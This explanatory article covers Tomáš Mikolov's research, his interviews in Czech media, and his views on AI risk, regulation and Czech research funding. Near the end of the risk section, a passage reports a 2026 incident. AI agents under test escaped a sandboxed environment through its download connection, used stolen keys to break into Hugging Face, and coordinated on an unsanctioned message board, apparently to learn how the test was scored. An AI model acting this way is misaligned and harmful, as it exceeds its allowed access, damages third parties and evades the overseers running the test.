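# Tomáš Mikolov's interviews in Czech media on AI, ChatGPT and Czech research

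## Who is Tomáš Mikolov, and which interviews has he given to Czech media?

Tomáš Mikolov, born in Šumperk in 1982, is a Czech computer scientist who works on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. His best-known work is word2vec, a method from 2013 for turning words into lists of numbers. He worked in the United States for Microsoft, Google and Facebook, returned to Prague in 2020 and later co-founded a company there. Since about 2018 he has given interviews to Czech newspapers, podcasts and video programmes about what artificial intelligence can do, whether it is dangerous, and the state of Czech research.

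Mikolov did his doctorate at Brno University of Technology. During it he spent six months of 2010 at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, a few months in Yoshua Bengio's machine-learning laboratory in Montréal, and three months at Microsoft Research in Redmond. He finished in 2012 with the dissertation *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* and joined Google Brain, Google's neural-network research group, where he led the development of word2vec. In 2014 he moved to Facebook AI Research, where he helped to develop fastText, free software from 2016 that computes a word's numerical representation from shorter sequences of letters, so it can represent words that weren't in its training data. This is useful for a language like Czech, where nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence. RICAIP's profile *Tomáš Mikolov* puts Microsoft after Google. This is probably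 a mistake, because the stay in Redmond was an internship and Microsoft published a report on the work in July 2012.

The Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) at the Czech Technical University in Prague hired Mikolov in spring 2020 to head a research group. CIIRC CTU's *Internationally acclaimed expert Tomáš Mikolov coming from Facebook AI to join CIIRC* credits the RICAIP project, a Czech-German research centre for advanced industrial production, with making his return possible. His group studied models that could improve through evolution. In 2025 he co-founded BottleCap AI with Jaroslav Beck and David Herel to make language models cheaper to run. In *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model*, the journalist Sedlák also names Stanislav Fořt among the people behind the company.

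On 28 October 2026, a Czech national holiday, President Petr Pavel gave Mikolov the Medal of Merit for services to the state in science and technology. Novinky's *Prezident předal státní vyznamenání, oceněno bylo 51 osobností* (2026) reported 51 honours that day. The ceremony took place in the Vladislav Hall of Prague Castle. According to Brno University of Technology's *Two BUT graduates received state honors from the President of the Republic*, another of its graduates, Filip Maleňák, was honoured there for creating a mobile app for calling an ambulance. In *Prezident udělil české státní vyznamenání dvěma známým ajťákům*, on the technology site Lupa.cz, Sedlák wrote that Mikolov's work is largely behind today's development of AI.

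### Language models and word2vec

A language model estimates which word, or fragment of a word, comes next in a text. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability, "Lyon" a low one and "banana" almost none. To write, the program picks a word according to those estimates, adds it to the text and starts again. ChatGPT produces its answers in this way, one fragment (or "token") at a time, after further training that turns a text-continuer into something that answers questions. The probability of a whole text is the product of all the single steps:

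P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ the next, and the upright bar means "given".

When Mikolov began his doctorate, researchers usually estimated these probabilities by counting word sequences. A three-word model, for instance, looks only at the last two words and checks how often each possible third word followed them in a large collection of text. To continue "The capital of France, as every schoolchild knows, is", the model uses only "knows, is" and ignores "France". Counting also treats every word as a separate item, so even a thousand sentences about the airport in Prague don't improve the model's predictions about the airport in Brno.

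In 2010 Mikolov and four colleagues presented a language model built on a recurrent neural network. It processes words in order and updates an internal state, a list of numbers, after each one, so words at the start of a sentence can still affect predictions at its end. The model beat the counting models at predicting text and at speech recognition, but training it took a lot of computing. His 2012 dissertation reported the best result published at that time on a standard text-prediction test drawn from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

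Word2vec deals with the Prague and Brno problem. Each word gets a vector, which is just a list of numbers, usually a few hundred of them, and the numbers are random at first. The program then moves through a very large body of text and pairs each word with its neighbours a few places to either side. (Each word in fact has two lists, v for when it stands in the middle and u for when it is somebody else's neighbour.) For every pair, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results to get a score, v · u, and converts the score into a probability that the pair is a real one:

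σ(v · u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·u))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the numbers so that this probability rises for pairs that occur in the text and falls for pairs drawn at random. A follow-up paper from 2013 introduced this use of random pairs, called negative sampling, and received the Test of Time Award in 2023 from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

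Words with similar uses end up with similar numbers, even though nobody tells the program what any word means. For example, "Prague" and "Paris" both appear near "airport", "mayor" and "capital", so training pushes their lists of numbers in similar directions.

The differences between vectors carry information too. Take invented numbers and only two entries per word:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Czechia | (2, 1) |
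| Prague | (2, 4) |
| France | (6, 1) |
| Paris | (6.1, 3.9) |

Prague minus Czechia is (0, 3), which represents the step from a country to its capital. Adding that step to France gives (6, 4), and the nearest word is Paris. In real vectors, no single entry stands for "is a capital", and the sums are only approximate and sometimes wrong. Mikolov had found the effect before word2vec, with Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig at Microsoft, in vectors taken from a recurrent language model. A common example is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

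ChatGPT is built on the transformer, a network design that other researchers at Google published in 2017 and that largely replaced recurrent networks. Word2vec cannot write a sentence, but a transformer also relies on learned lists of numbers, looking one up for each token as its first step. It trains by predicting the next piece of text, which was the task of Mikolov's dissertation. Ilya Sutskever, who worked with Mikolov at Google on matching word vectors between languages, cited Mikolov's language models in an influential 2014 paper on machine translation and a year later co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

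Mikolov is an obvious person for Czech journalists to ask about ChatGPT, because he was working on neural language models more than a decade before the public had heard of them. Sedlák is generous in crediting him with so much of the present boom, but the credit has a real basis. Mikolov also helped to improve Google Translate, as CIIRC CTU says. The popular claim that he taught Google to translate is weaker, since the service had been running since 2006, six years before he joined the company. The Czech AI entrepreneur Jan Tyl made that claim in the headline of an interview summary he posted in 2019.

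### The interviews

The first group of interviews dates from 2018, when Mikolov was still at Facebook. The likely occasion was the Neuron Prize, a Czech award for scientific discovery. Melting Pot Forum's *Tomáš Mikolov (CZE)* calls it the 2018 prize, while RICAIP says he received it at the start of 2019. The earlier date fits better, because *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!* (Tyl, 2018) already introduces him as a recent winner. That post, on the blog of Tyl's company, summarises two interviews, one for the business daily Hospodářské noviny and one for the online interview programme DVTV. *He Taught Google to Translate, Now He Works on Artificial Intelligence* (Tyl, 2019) covers a third, for the news site iDNES.

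Eight appearances have a confirmed outlet, and all but one of them can be dated at least to the year:

| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Occasion or subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hospodářské noviny | Safety and prospects of AI; probably the Neuron Prize | Article in Czech; brief English summary by Tyl |
| 2018 | DVTV | How far off AI is; probably the Neuron Prize | Video in Czech; same summary by Tyl |
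| 11 December 2018 | iDNES | His work at Facebook; how scientists and companies present AI | Article in Czech; brief English summary by Tyl |
| August 2020 | CzechCrunch podcast | Start-ups and AI; his years abroad | Audio in Czech |
| 16 October 2021 | Seznam Zprávy, Pavel Kasík | His career and why he returned | Article in Czech |
| 13 June 2022 | iDNES, joint interview with Pavel Kordík | Money for AI research in Prague | Article in Czech; summary by a language model |
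| January 2024 | Podcast of Čestmír Strakatý | Dangers of AI; Czech and European research | Audio in Czech; only part is free |
| Undated, after his return | Studio N (Deník N), Filip Titlbach and Vítek Svoboda | Live debate at the Academia Film Olomouc festival | Audio in Czech |

Some of these dates rest on indirect evidence. The two for iDNES come from codes in the articles' web addresses. For Strakatý's podcast, CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý* gives the month but no year. The institute's previous news item was about a "fake" Joe Biden, apparently the imitation of his voice in automated phone calls to American voters in January 2024, which suggests that the podcast is also from 2024.

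The Studio N recording is a debate rather than an interview. According to CIIRC CTU, Mikolov shared the stage with the journalist Petr Koubský and Karolína Poliaková, who handled public relations for the university's AI centre, and they discussed how intelligent AI is and what it will give people and take from them.

Four of the eight interviews are written articles: one in Hospodářské noviny, two on iDNES and one in Seznam Zprávy, whose headline translates roughly as "His trick in the US kick-started the development of AI. Why did the expert return?" The other four are recordings in Czech. Only part of Strakatý's podcast is free, and CIIRC CTU directs listeners to Spotify for it. The institute's notice quotes Strakatý's own blurb for the episode, including the line that AI is no threat. Because the blurb is promotional, it is a poor guide to whether or how Mikolov qualified that claim.

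The English summaries need some care. Tyl combines the Hospodářské noviny and DVTV interviews in two short paragraphs, so a remark in them could come from either. In his post on the iDNES interview of December 2018, Tyl mixes Mikolov's views with his own agreement, and the one sentence he puts in quotation marks is a translation. The post on the joint interview with Kordík, a Czech computer scientist, is the least reliable, because Tyl (2022), in *And now, a post from AI (summary from GPT-3)*, used GPT-3 to write the summary. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, often made up quotations, and the post opens with a statement in quotation marks, attributed to Mikolov, that Prague has to put more money into AI to keep up with rival cities in Europe. The post is still good evidence that the interview took place, though it is no evidence of Mikolov's wording.

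Titles also change in translation. CIIRC CTU's *Czechcrunch podcast* has Mikolov saying that "some" start-ups talk about AI just to be cool. The Czech title, still legible in the web address, has "often", a harsher charge. It also has him saying that Mark Zuckerberg lured him to Facebook.

Several other interviews are more peripheral. *An Interesting Interview with the Czech AI Legend* (Tyl, 2018) links to one on the financial site Roklen24, from 2018 or earlier, whose title begins "Most of what we read about AI today". CIIRC CTU's *Podcast with Tomáš Mikolov* announces an undated audio episode of the Czech Metaverse Podcast, in Czech, about AI in virtual worlds and how AI might replace people. RICAIP (2020) published a conversation with him on 23 June 2020 about why he chose CIIRC and what research he planned, though this is an employer's publicity rather than journalism.

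Mikolov has certainly given more interviews than the eight above. In January 2024, *Tomáš Mikolov claims that AI regulation is created by people who know* (2024), a post on Tyl's company blog, alphai.cz, complained that "about five interviews" with him had little to offer on European AI law, and regulation is not the announced subject of any of the eight. The dated interviews also become less frequent as his career changes. All of them predate his co-founding of BottleCap AI, and Sedlák's item on the medal is a news report that does not quote him. The interviews are therefore a better record of his time as a Facebook researcher and Prague academic than as a company founder.

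## What has he said about ChatGPT, the prospects of AI and its risks?

In 2018 Mikolov thought that artificial intelligence was still a long way off and that researchers might be going about it the wrong way. Four years later a language model, ChatGPT, could hold a fluent conversation. He was optimistic about the dangers of AI in 2018 and still played them down in 2024.

### A computer that can communicate like a human

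According to Tyl's summary of the 2018 interviews, Mikolov defined artificial intelligence as a computer that can communicate like a human. The image recognisers and recommendation systems that companies were selling as AI at the time fall well short of that. The definition resembles Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Mikolov expected progress to come from a discovery sufficiently different from what researchers were then exploring, and he did not believe in the "ant-like work" of gradual improvement, because much of what people once believed had turned out to be a mistake.

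His own career is good evidence for this. Neural networks, then a minority interest, replaced the counting models that most of his colleagues were refining. But neural networks were already decades old in 2010, and they had become practical largely because computers had become faster.

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni had already argued that an intelligent machine needs above all to communicate and to learn. They proposed teaching one somewhat like a child. A teacher program sends the machine text, the machine answers in text, and it gets a reward when it does the right thing. It starts with trivial commands and builds on them to learn harder ones. Mikolov discussed this plan with the Czech programmer Radim Řehůřek in the podcast *Tomáš Mikolov on word2vec and AI research at Microsoft, Google, Facebook*. Nobody knew how to make a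 machine learn so much from so little instruction, which helps to explain why he was hoping for a breakthrough.

He also thought the public was getting a distorted picture. In Tyl's account of the iDNES interview of December 2018, Mikolov considered most scientific papers somewhat exaggerated, discussed how marketing influences AI, and said Elon Musk is no scientist but knows how to sell science. On the CzechCrunch podcast in August 2020, he complained about start-ups that talk about AI to be cool, and CIIRC put the remark in its headline. The complaint fits his definition of AI as a computer that communicates like a person, since a program for forecasting sales wouldn't qualify. It has less force now that any start-up can rent a conversational model.

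### What he said once ChatGPT existed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *CEE Journey to AI Excellence*, a 2023 interview with The Recursive, which covers start-ups in Central and Eastern Europe, Mikolov spoke of that year's boom in language models and a huge demand for people who understood them. He named four fundamental problems that he wanted his research group to work on, which he evidently did not think ChatGPT had solved: unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), long-term memory, spontaneous evolution and the growth of complexity.

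Memory is the easiest of these to see. The first ChatGPT could use only the most recent few thousand words of a conversation, and talking to it did not change the network, so a user who explained something one day had to explain it again the next. Later versions save notes and reread them, which helps but still falls short of learning continuously.

In autumn 2024 Mikolov discussed how to advance AI with Rich Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Krutský (2024) reported in *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton* that Sutton considered training on fixed collections of examples very limiting, but that he and Mikolov agreed it might remain a necessary part of systems that learn from rewards or by evolution. Their view has held up well, since developers now train a model to predict text first and use rewards afterwards.

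On a plain reading, ChatGPT's successors meet the 2018 definition that Tyl recorded. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and then say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. The definition mentions only communication, so a machine that people usually mistake for a person meets it. A defender of Mikolov could answer that five minutes is short and that the 2015 roadmap also asked for continual learning.

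Mikolov has a claim to part of the credit, because his models were much better at prediction than earlier ones and he gave the code away, so others could build on them. The Recursive goes too far in saying that his free software package from 2010 demonstrated large neural language models and text generation for the first time. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had published a neural language model in 2003, and Claude Shannon generated text from word statistics in 1948.

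In a December 2023 Facebook post, Mikolov wrote that he had proposed translating with a single neural language model, trained on pairs of sentences, and had discussed the idea at Google with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le. He said they published it as "sequence to sequence" after he left, without crediting him. Le publicly disputed this. The dispute matters because that work led fairly directly to the transformer, but outsiders can't settle it without records from 2013.

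### New ideas or bigger models?

By late 2026, language models can do far more than converse. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts this at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour.

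According to Český rozhlas' *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of drawing on his work and refusing to acknowledge it. Petr Koubský, the journalist who had debated AI with Mikolov in Olomouc, said that somebody should get the million but nobody knows who.

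So Mikolov was wrong that AI was "a long way off", at least as he defined it. A few years after ChatGPT's release, Petr Koňas, the AI ambassador of Brno University of Technology, also expected human-level AI to take 20 years or more. Human-level AI is a more demanding standard than Mikolov's because it covers most mental tasks, and a high score on software tasks doesn't show that a model has met it.

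Mikolov's other prediction, that AI would need a breakthrough, is harder to judge. The transformer was already a year old when he spoke, so it cannot be the discovery he was waiting for. The work that followed seems largely ant-like. Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI enlarged its GPT models from 117 million adjustable numbers to 175 billion, roughly 1,500 times as many, but kept the basic design. Sutton told the Prague audience in 2024 that this approach would soon run into diminishing returns, since the technology behind language models was at least seven years old and algorithms had barely improved.

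Progress continued, but the method changed. From 2024 developers trained models with rewards for reaching correct answers through long written reasoning, which led to much of the progress in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning is an old idea, so this was a new combination of known parts. On balance, progress since 2018 looks more like gradual improvement than the single discovery Mikolov had in mind. He could still be right about continual learning.

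### ThinkingCap

His company, BottleCap AI, now makes gradual improvements to models that other companies give away. It trains them a little further so that they reason more briefly. Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the user waits and pays for each one. Jarvis AI's *Beck a Mikolov zrychlili lokální AI* (2026) described the company's approach as a bet on efficiency and on running models without the cloud, instead of on raw power.

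The first ThinkingCap model came out in summer 2026 and is a modified version of Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B*, Mikolov and ten colleagues compared the two on twelve tests that they had not used in training. Five of them show the range:

| Test | Accuracy: Qwen → ThinkingCap (%) | Average reasoning tokens: Qwen → ThinkingCap |
|---|---|---|
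| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 85.5 → 83.8 | 10,777 → 3,351 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 93.9 → 93.9 | 947 → 406 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (mathematics contest) | 88.0 → 84.7 | 39,277 → 27,388 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.7 → 84.3 | 15,744 → 10,158 |
| Claw-Eval (tasks for agents) | 87.0 → 84.4 | 919 → 689 |

Across all twelve tests, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.7% and the model used 45.8% fewer reasoning tokens, slightly less than the 50% reduction BottleCap AI advertises. The tradeoff is worthwhile for most purposes. On a thousand of the science questions, the model would use about 7.4 million fewer tokens and give roughly 17 more wrong answers, though the difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. Programming scores improved, probably in part because the original model more often reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. ThinkingCap refused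 harmful requests about as often as the original.

The savings are smaller where reasoning is longest. BottleCap AI averages the percentage saved on each question, so a short, easy question counts as much as a long one. For the mathematics contest this gives 38%, but the average length, which the bill depends on, fell by only 30%.

BottleCap AI does not name its training algorithm. khudgins, in *Ornith-1.0-9B-ThinkingCap*, reproduced the approach on a smaller model with a technique called GRPO and shortened its reasoning on mathematics prompts by 74%. In GRPO the model writes several answers to the same question, a rule scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose the rule gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.1 for every thousand tokens:

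| Answer | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 6,000 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | −0.5 |

The average is 0.15. Training reinforces both correct answers, the short one more strongly, and discourages both wrong ones, so the model does not learn to be brief at any price. (The scoring rule here is invented; real ones differ in detail.)

Four more models followed by autumn 2026. For the second, based on Qwen3.8-27B, Sedlák reported an average saving of 37% and an accuracy figure of 0.86 percentage points, presumably a loss. His article *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu* reports that the free versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash Next save almost 39% on average. BottleCap AI also sells "Pro" versions of both, which save 62% and 60%. This is useful engineering on top of other companies' models, but it is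 far from the breakthrough Mikolov was hoping for in 2018.

### Is AI dangerous?

Mikolov accepted in the 2018 interviews that stronger technology brings greater risk. According to Tyl's summary, he added that he is an optimist and that AI will be safer than weapons. Tyl does not record his reasons, but the simplest argument is that people build weapons to do harm and AI to do useful work, and they have good reason to fix AI when it goes wrong.

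Czech specialists have drawn the same comparison less optimistically. The AI consultant Jan Romportl told CNN Prima News that AI could bring the United States and China to the negotiating table, as nuclear weapons did with the United States and the Soviet Union. On this view, weapons are a tolerable danger partly because governments negotiated limits on them. Ondřej Vaněk of the company Blindspot Solutions doubted that limits on AI would work as well, because it will be hard to regulate something smarter than we are.

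In August 2018, at a conference on human-level AI that the company GoodAI organised in Prague, Mikolov asked, "What if actually not achieving A.I. is the biggest existential threat for humans?" (quoted by Brown in *Not Creating A.I. May Be a Bigger Threat to Humanity*). He reasoned that technology is getting more complex and people are producing more artificial substances that could end up in the environment, yet humans are very bad at predicting what will happen in 20 or 30 years. He suggested that a smarter machine, in some kind of symbiosis with people, might help them avoid disasters.

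Mikolov has a fair point that doing without AI has risks too, but few of his opponents that day wanted to do without it. Futurism's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Could Run The World Better Than Humans Ever Could* reported that many other speakers feared misuse and that most panellists wanted to agree on rules before anyone needed them. Mikolov's argument does not address that position, since people can agree on rules first and still build AI.

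Two Czech academics question whether AI would make up for human weaknesses. Koňas, himself an optimist, warned that AI mirrors people, who risk creating a more advanced version of their own imperfections. Michal Pěchouček, rector of the Czech Technical University, isn't afraid of machines taking over either, but he said in an interview reported by Goldbergerová (2026) that the biggest danger is people gradually losing the ability to make decisions for themselves. This is the strongest objection to Mikolov's idea of symbiosis, because the danger grows as the machine's advice gets better. The premise that people forecast badly is also awkward for an optimist, because a promise that AI will be safe is itself a forecast, and Mikolov's own estimate of how far off AI was did not hold for long.

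Since ChatGPT's release, Mikolov has mostly argued that fear of AI is out of proportion. In 2023 he told The Recursive that AI deserves the same level of ethical discussion as the internet, social networks or smartphones, and that the current amount was "overblown". He saw American and Chinese dominance of the industry as the biggest threat. Strakatý summed up the January 2024 podcast as "AI is not a threat" in the blurb that CIIRC CTU reproduced. In the conversation with Sutton that autumn, both men criticised Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, for warning about AI. They wondered whether AI was anything more than a continuation of technological progress. Krutský, himself an AI researcher at the Czech Technical University, asked readers whether optimism like Sutton's shouldn't rest on a concrete weighing of risks and benefits, a question that also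 applies to Mikolov.

An incident in July 2026 tested the smartphone comparison. OpenAI was checking how well its models could find weaknesses in software and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping attackers. Czech Technical University's *AI Models on the Run* describes a closed environment with one outside connection, meant only for downloading tools. The AI used that connection to reach the open internet and used stolen keys to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

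Viliam Lisý, a researcher at the university, pointed out on Czech Television that the case was unusual because nobody had told the AI to escape. It escaped, and hacked a company along the way, to complete the task it had been given. Smartphones and social networks can do a lot of damage, but they don't break into a third party's computers to complete an assignment. Mikolov can fairly say that this was no Terminator, since people had removed the safeguards and the agents were pursuing a test result, not power. The incident doesn't refute his claim about weapons either, since weapons kill large numbers of people every year. But it counts heavily against the claim that "AI is not a threat", because it shows that a machine with a goal, enough skill and a badly guarded way out can do harm without hostile intentions.

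### Regulation

Mikolov says that people who know nothing about the technology are writing the rules for it, according to alphai.cz, which does not date the interview it draws on. He made a milder version of the point to The Recursive in 2023. He said there that some of the European plans he had seen were "clearly prepared by non-experts" who had not consulted the AI community. He wanted rules that protect both citizens and Europe's technology industry from harm, but admitted that he did not follow the subject closely.

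A writer on alphai.cz replies that many critics know equally little about the law. The writer had heard no specific objection from Mikolov to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, only that regulation is a problem but sometimes works, as in China. This is a serious weakness in Mikolov's case, because an engineer who thinks laymen drafted a law badly should be able to point to a bad clause.

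The charge that nobody asked the experts is also doubtful. CETE-P's *Regulation of AI is necessary for ethical reasons*, an account of a workshop at a Prague centre for technology ethics, reports that a member of the European Commission's advisory group on AI said the Act resulted from a long process that began with that group. The group had 52 members, several of them AI researchers. Mikolov has debated AI and regulation with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher from the same centre, in a podcast listed in České podcasty's *Artificial Intelligence, New Technologies and a New Social System?*.

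Mikolov has some support from Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the AI Act's first draft. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes Mazzini as saying in September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. The Commission had published the draft in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, when negotiations were already under way. Mazzini was criticising haste and alarm, though, rather than ignorance.

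## What has he said about education and about AI research in the Czech Republic and Europe?

Mikolov's complaints about the Czech Republic mostly concern money rather than rules. He came home in 2020 to do basic research at a public university. Five years later he gave up the post, having won no significant grant, and turned to his own company.

### Why he came back

Mikolov had lived in California, New York and Paris by the time he left Facebook. He told CIIRC CTU in 2020 that he had seen everything there was to see in his field. He had already worked with winners of the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and had never cared about a post at MIT or Stanford. He said "great research can be done more or less anywhere", because basic research mainly needs good ideas. He added that Prague has better public transport than New York and that its people are less aggressive.

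Jan Šedivý of CIIRC invited Mikolov, who also talked to Josef Urban and Josef Šivic there. He liked that several people at the institute had, like him, come back from leading laboratories abroad. His post was one of three new research positions at RICAIP, which had money from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme.

He thought ordinary neural networks learned inefficiently. A network that has seen a million pictures of cats and dogs can tell them apart, he said, but it makes mistakes on kittens and puppies and has to be trained again from the beginning. This was too harsh even in 2020, when researchers routinely adapted trained networks with fairly few new pictures. He proposed to study complex systems instead, in which many simple elements interact and abilities develop gradually, as in evolution, without a programmer specifying them. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such a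 system.

GoodAI, the Prague company at whose conference he had spoken in 2018, paid for part of this work. According to CIIRC CTU's *GoodAI grant for Tomáš Mikolov*, his was the first award from a $300,000 programme meant for several research groups. The project built on novelty search, an idea of the American researcher Kenneth Stanley. Training normally rewards a program for getting closer to a goal, which can go wrong in a maze. If a dead end runs right up to the wall beside the exit, the program earns a high reward for walking into it and learns to stay there. Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards a program for ending up where others have not. A common measure is the average distance to the k nearest end points of other runs:

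novelty(x) = [d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, xₖ)] / k

Here x is where the program stopped, x₁ to xₖ are the nearest places where others stopped, and d is the distance between two places. With k = 2, a program in the crowded dead end whose nearest neighbours are both 1 away scores 1. A program in an empty corridor whose nearest neighbours are 6 and 8 away scores 7. The second program survives and produces variants of itself even if it is further from the exit, and after enough rounds one of the variants may find the way out. Mikolov's team planned to reward agents in virtual mazes for reaching new areas, and to vary both the mazes and the rewards to see what produces new behaviour. A large world, however, allows endless behaviour that is new but useless.

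### What he thinks is wrong

In his iDNES interview of December 2018, Mikolov complained that, in Tyl's summary, Czech science has ideas and results but struggles to defend them. Mikolov called it "a terrible shame" that people neglect presentation and lose the credit for their work. The problem is not only Czech, since he later said that he had lost credit himself at Google. Koňas, the AI ambassador in Brno, told Brno University of Technology that a remark by Mikolov about the "autism" of some scientists was unfortunate, but conceded that the public often has no chance of understanding what researchers do. He suggested that AI could help to explain it.

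In a joint iDNES interview with Kordík in June 2022, Mikolov's message was that Prague must invest more in AI, if the GPT-3 summary that Tyl posted can be trusted. His later statements are consistent with this.

Mikolov gave his fullest account of the problems facing Czech AI research in a 2023 interview with The Recursive. He said that he had found good people more easily than the money to pay them, and that public funding for AI research was "almost non-existent". He considered Czech students, researchers and engineers as good as any in Europe, and said Czech groups in computer vision and speech recognition were known worldwide. But he warned that the Czech Republic, which had led Eastern Europe in AI research, would soon be overtaken by Poland and Bulgaria because they were investing seriously. He also said the country would lose much of its talent if the "catastrophic situation" continued.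 He wanted a Czech AI institute modelled on Poland's IDEAS NCBR, where universities, research institutes and industry would work together. He also wanted more people who know how to turn research into products.

The comparison with Bulgaria was fair, since its government had promised INSAIT, a new institute in Sofia, about $100 million over ten years. The Polish model looks weaker now, because a change of director at IDEAS NCBR in autumn 2024 led to protests and resignations among its scientists. Because a national institute concentrates money and talent, a quarrel at the top can do more damage.

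Low pay gives people another reason to leave. CNN Prima NEWS reported, apparently in 2021, that Czechs in general earned about half as much as Germans, even after adjusting for lower prices.

Mikolov thinks all of Europe has the same problem. He told The Recursive that the EU was lagging behind the rest of the world. In his blurb for the January 2024 podcast, which CIIRC CTU reproduced, Strakatý wrote that Europe and the Czech Republic were "tragically lagging behind". According to *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, the AI consultant Romportl told a Prague conference in March 2025 that the French company Mistral, Europe's only contender, was to GPT or Claude what the football club Slovan Liberec is to Arsenal or Barcelona. BottleCap AI's own products also suggest that Europe is behind, because they are modified versions of Chinese and American models.

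### Five years without a significant grant

In the same blurb, Strakatý said his guest "returned home to do science and is rather disappointed". Mikolov complained again that November when he accepted a prize at the Czech AI Awards. According to CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov received the AI Award 2024 for his long-term contribution*, he said that the country had top talent but still underfunded AI projects, and he called for systemic changes in education and support for science.

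Mikolov left the Czech Technical University (CTU) on 27 March 2025, the day of the conference where Romportl spoke. A panel there that included Vladimír Mařík, CIIRC's scientific director, discussed how the country could be strong in AI if its best scientists went abroad or worked at home for foreign companies. Mikolov did neither. RICAIP still listed him as "on a leave of absence" in December 2025, so either he kept some formal tie or nobody had updated the page.

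The institute took his side. In CIIRC CTU's *Background to the departure of top scientist Mikolov*, Mařík called the evaluation of his projects "amateurish and unqualified" and said that bureaucrats who don't understand the field increasingly make the decisions. The institute added that Mikolov had stayed for years despite repeated offers from abroad. CIIRC CTU's *Question marks around Czech grants not only for AI research*, a summary of a Lupa.cz article, reports that he had received no significant grant in five years and that two other leading AI researchers, Šivic and Michal Pěchouček, had similar experiences. It also includes the complaint that people from outside a field often judge its grants.

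The Czech Science Foundation (GACR), the country's main public funder of basic research, describes its procedure very differently. GACR (2025) calls it transparent and says that it has several stages and that more than 400 Czech experts assess the projects. Its then president, Petr Baldrian, told Šmídková (2024) that the system is inspired by the European Research Council, which funds ambitious basic research in Europe, and that it preserves the foundation's credibility. CIIRC does not say which agencies rejected Mikolov, so GACR's defence may not apply to his case.

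Mařík and Baldrian both had an institution to defend. The charge about bureaucrats looks wrong for GACR, because scientists sit on its panels. The charge about outsiders is more plausible. GACR (2024) lists funded projects on infrared glass, nanoparticle sources and drug-delivery polymers under technical sciences. The foundation divides that field among several panels, but an expert reviewer can still know little about artificial evolution.

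Good AI researchers do win Czech grants. In November 2024 CIIRC CTU announced that Urban, one of the colleagues who had attracted Mikolov to the institute, had won prestigious grants from GACR. In a later round CTU's electrical engineering faculty won nine grants, which prg.ai's *newsletter #57* calls the best result of any institution in the technical sciences. But nine is a small number for the most successful institution, and not all of the grants will be for AI.

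Mikolov's description of basic research helps explain why a panel might turn him down. He compared it to roulette, with a scientist trying twenty or thirty ideas, of which four work and one finds a practical use. According to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Petr Baldrian* (2023), GACR had given more than CZK 71 billion to over 20,000 projects in 30 years, or roughly CZK 3.5 million each. At that rate, thirty ideas cost about CZK 105 million, and the one success has to be worth more than that to cover the cost. A panel that ranks proposals by their chance of success will reject nearly all thirty, including the one that would have paid for the rest.

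But a rejection doesn't prove that the reviewers were incompetent. In 2020 Mikolov bet on artificial evolution, and most of the progress since then has come from neural language models, the field he was already known for. If his applications followed his 2020 plan, reviewers had reasonable grounds for scepticism.

### What the state has paid for since

Others had complained before Mikolov. Lenka Kučerová, director of prg.ai, an association that wants to make Prague a European centre of AI, told CNN Prima NEWS that the government "systematically" failed to fund AI despite its strategies and declarations. She thought the state had to act because few Czech companies had the vision and the means to support scientists for long. In 2024 her colleague Lukáš Kačena criticised the national AI strategy for lacking clear priorities, according to prg.ai's *newsletter #44*. He has since become the government's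 commissioner for AI.

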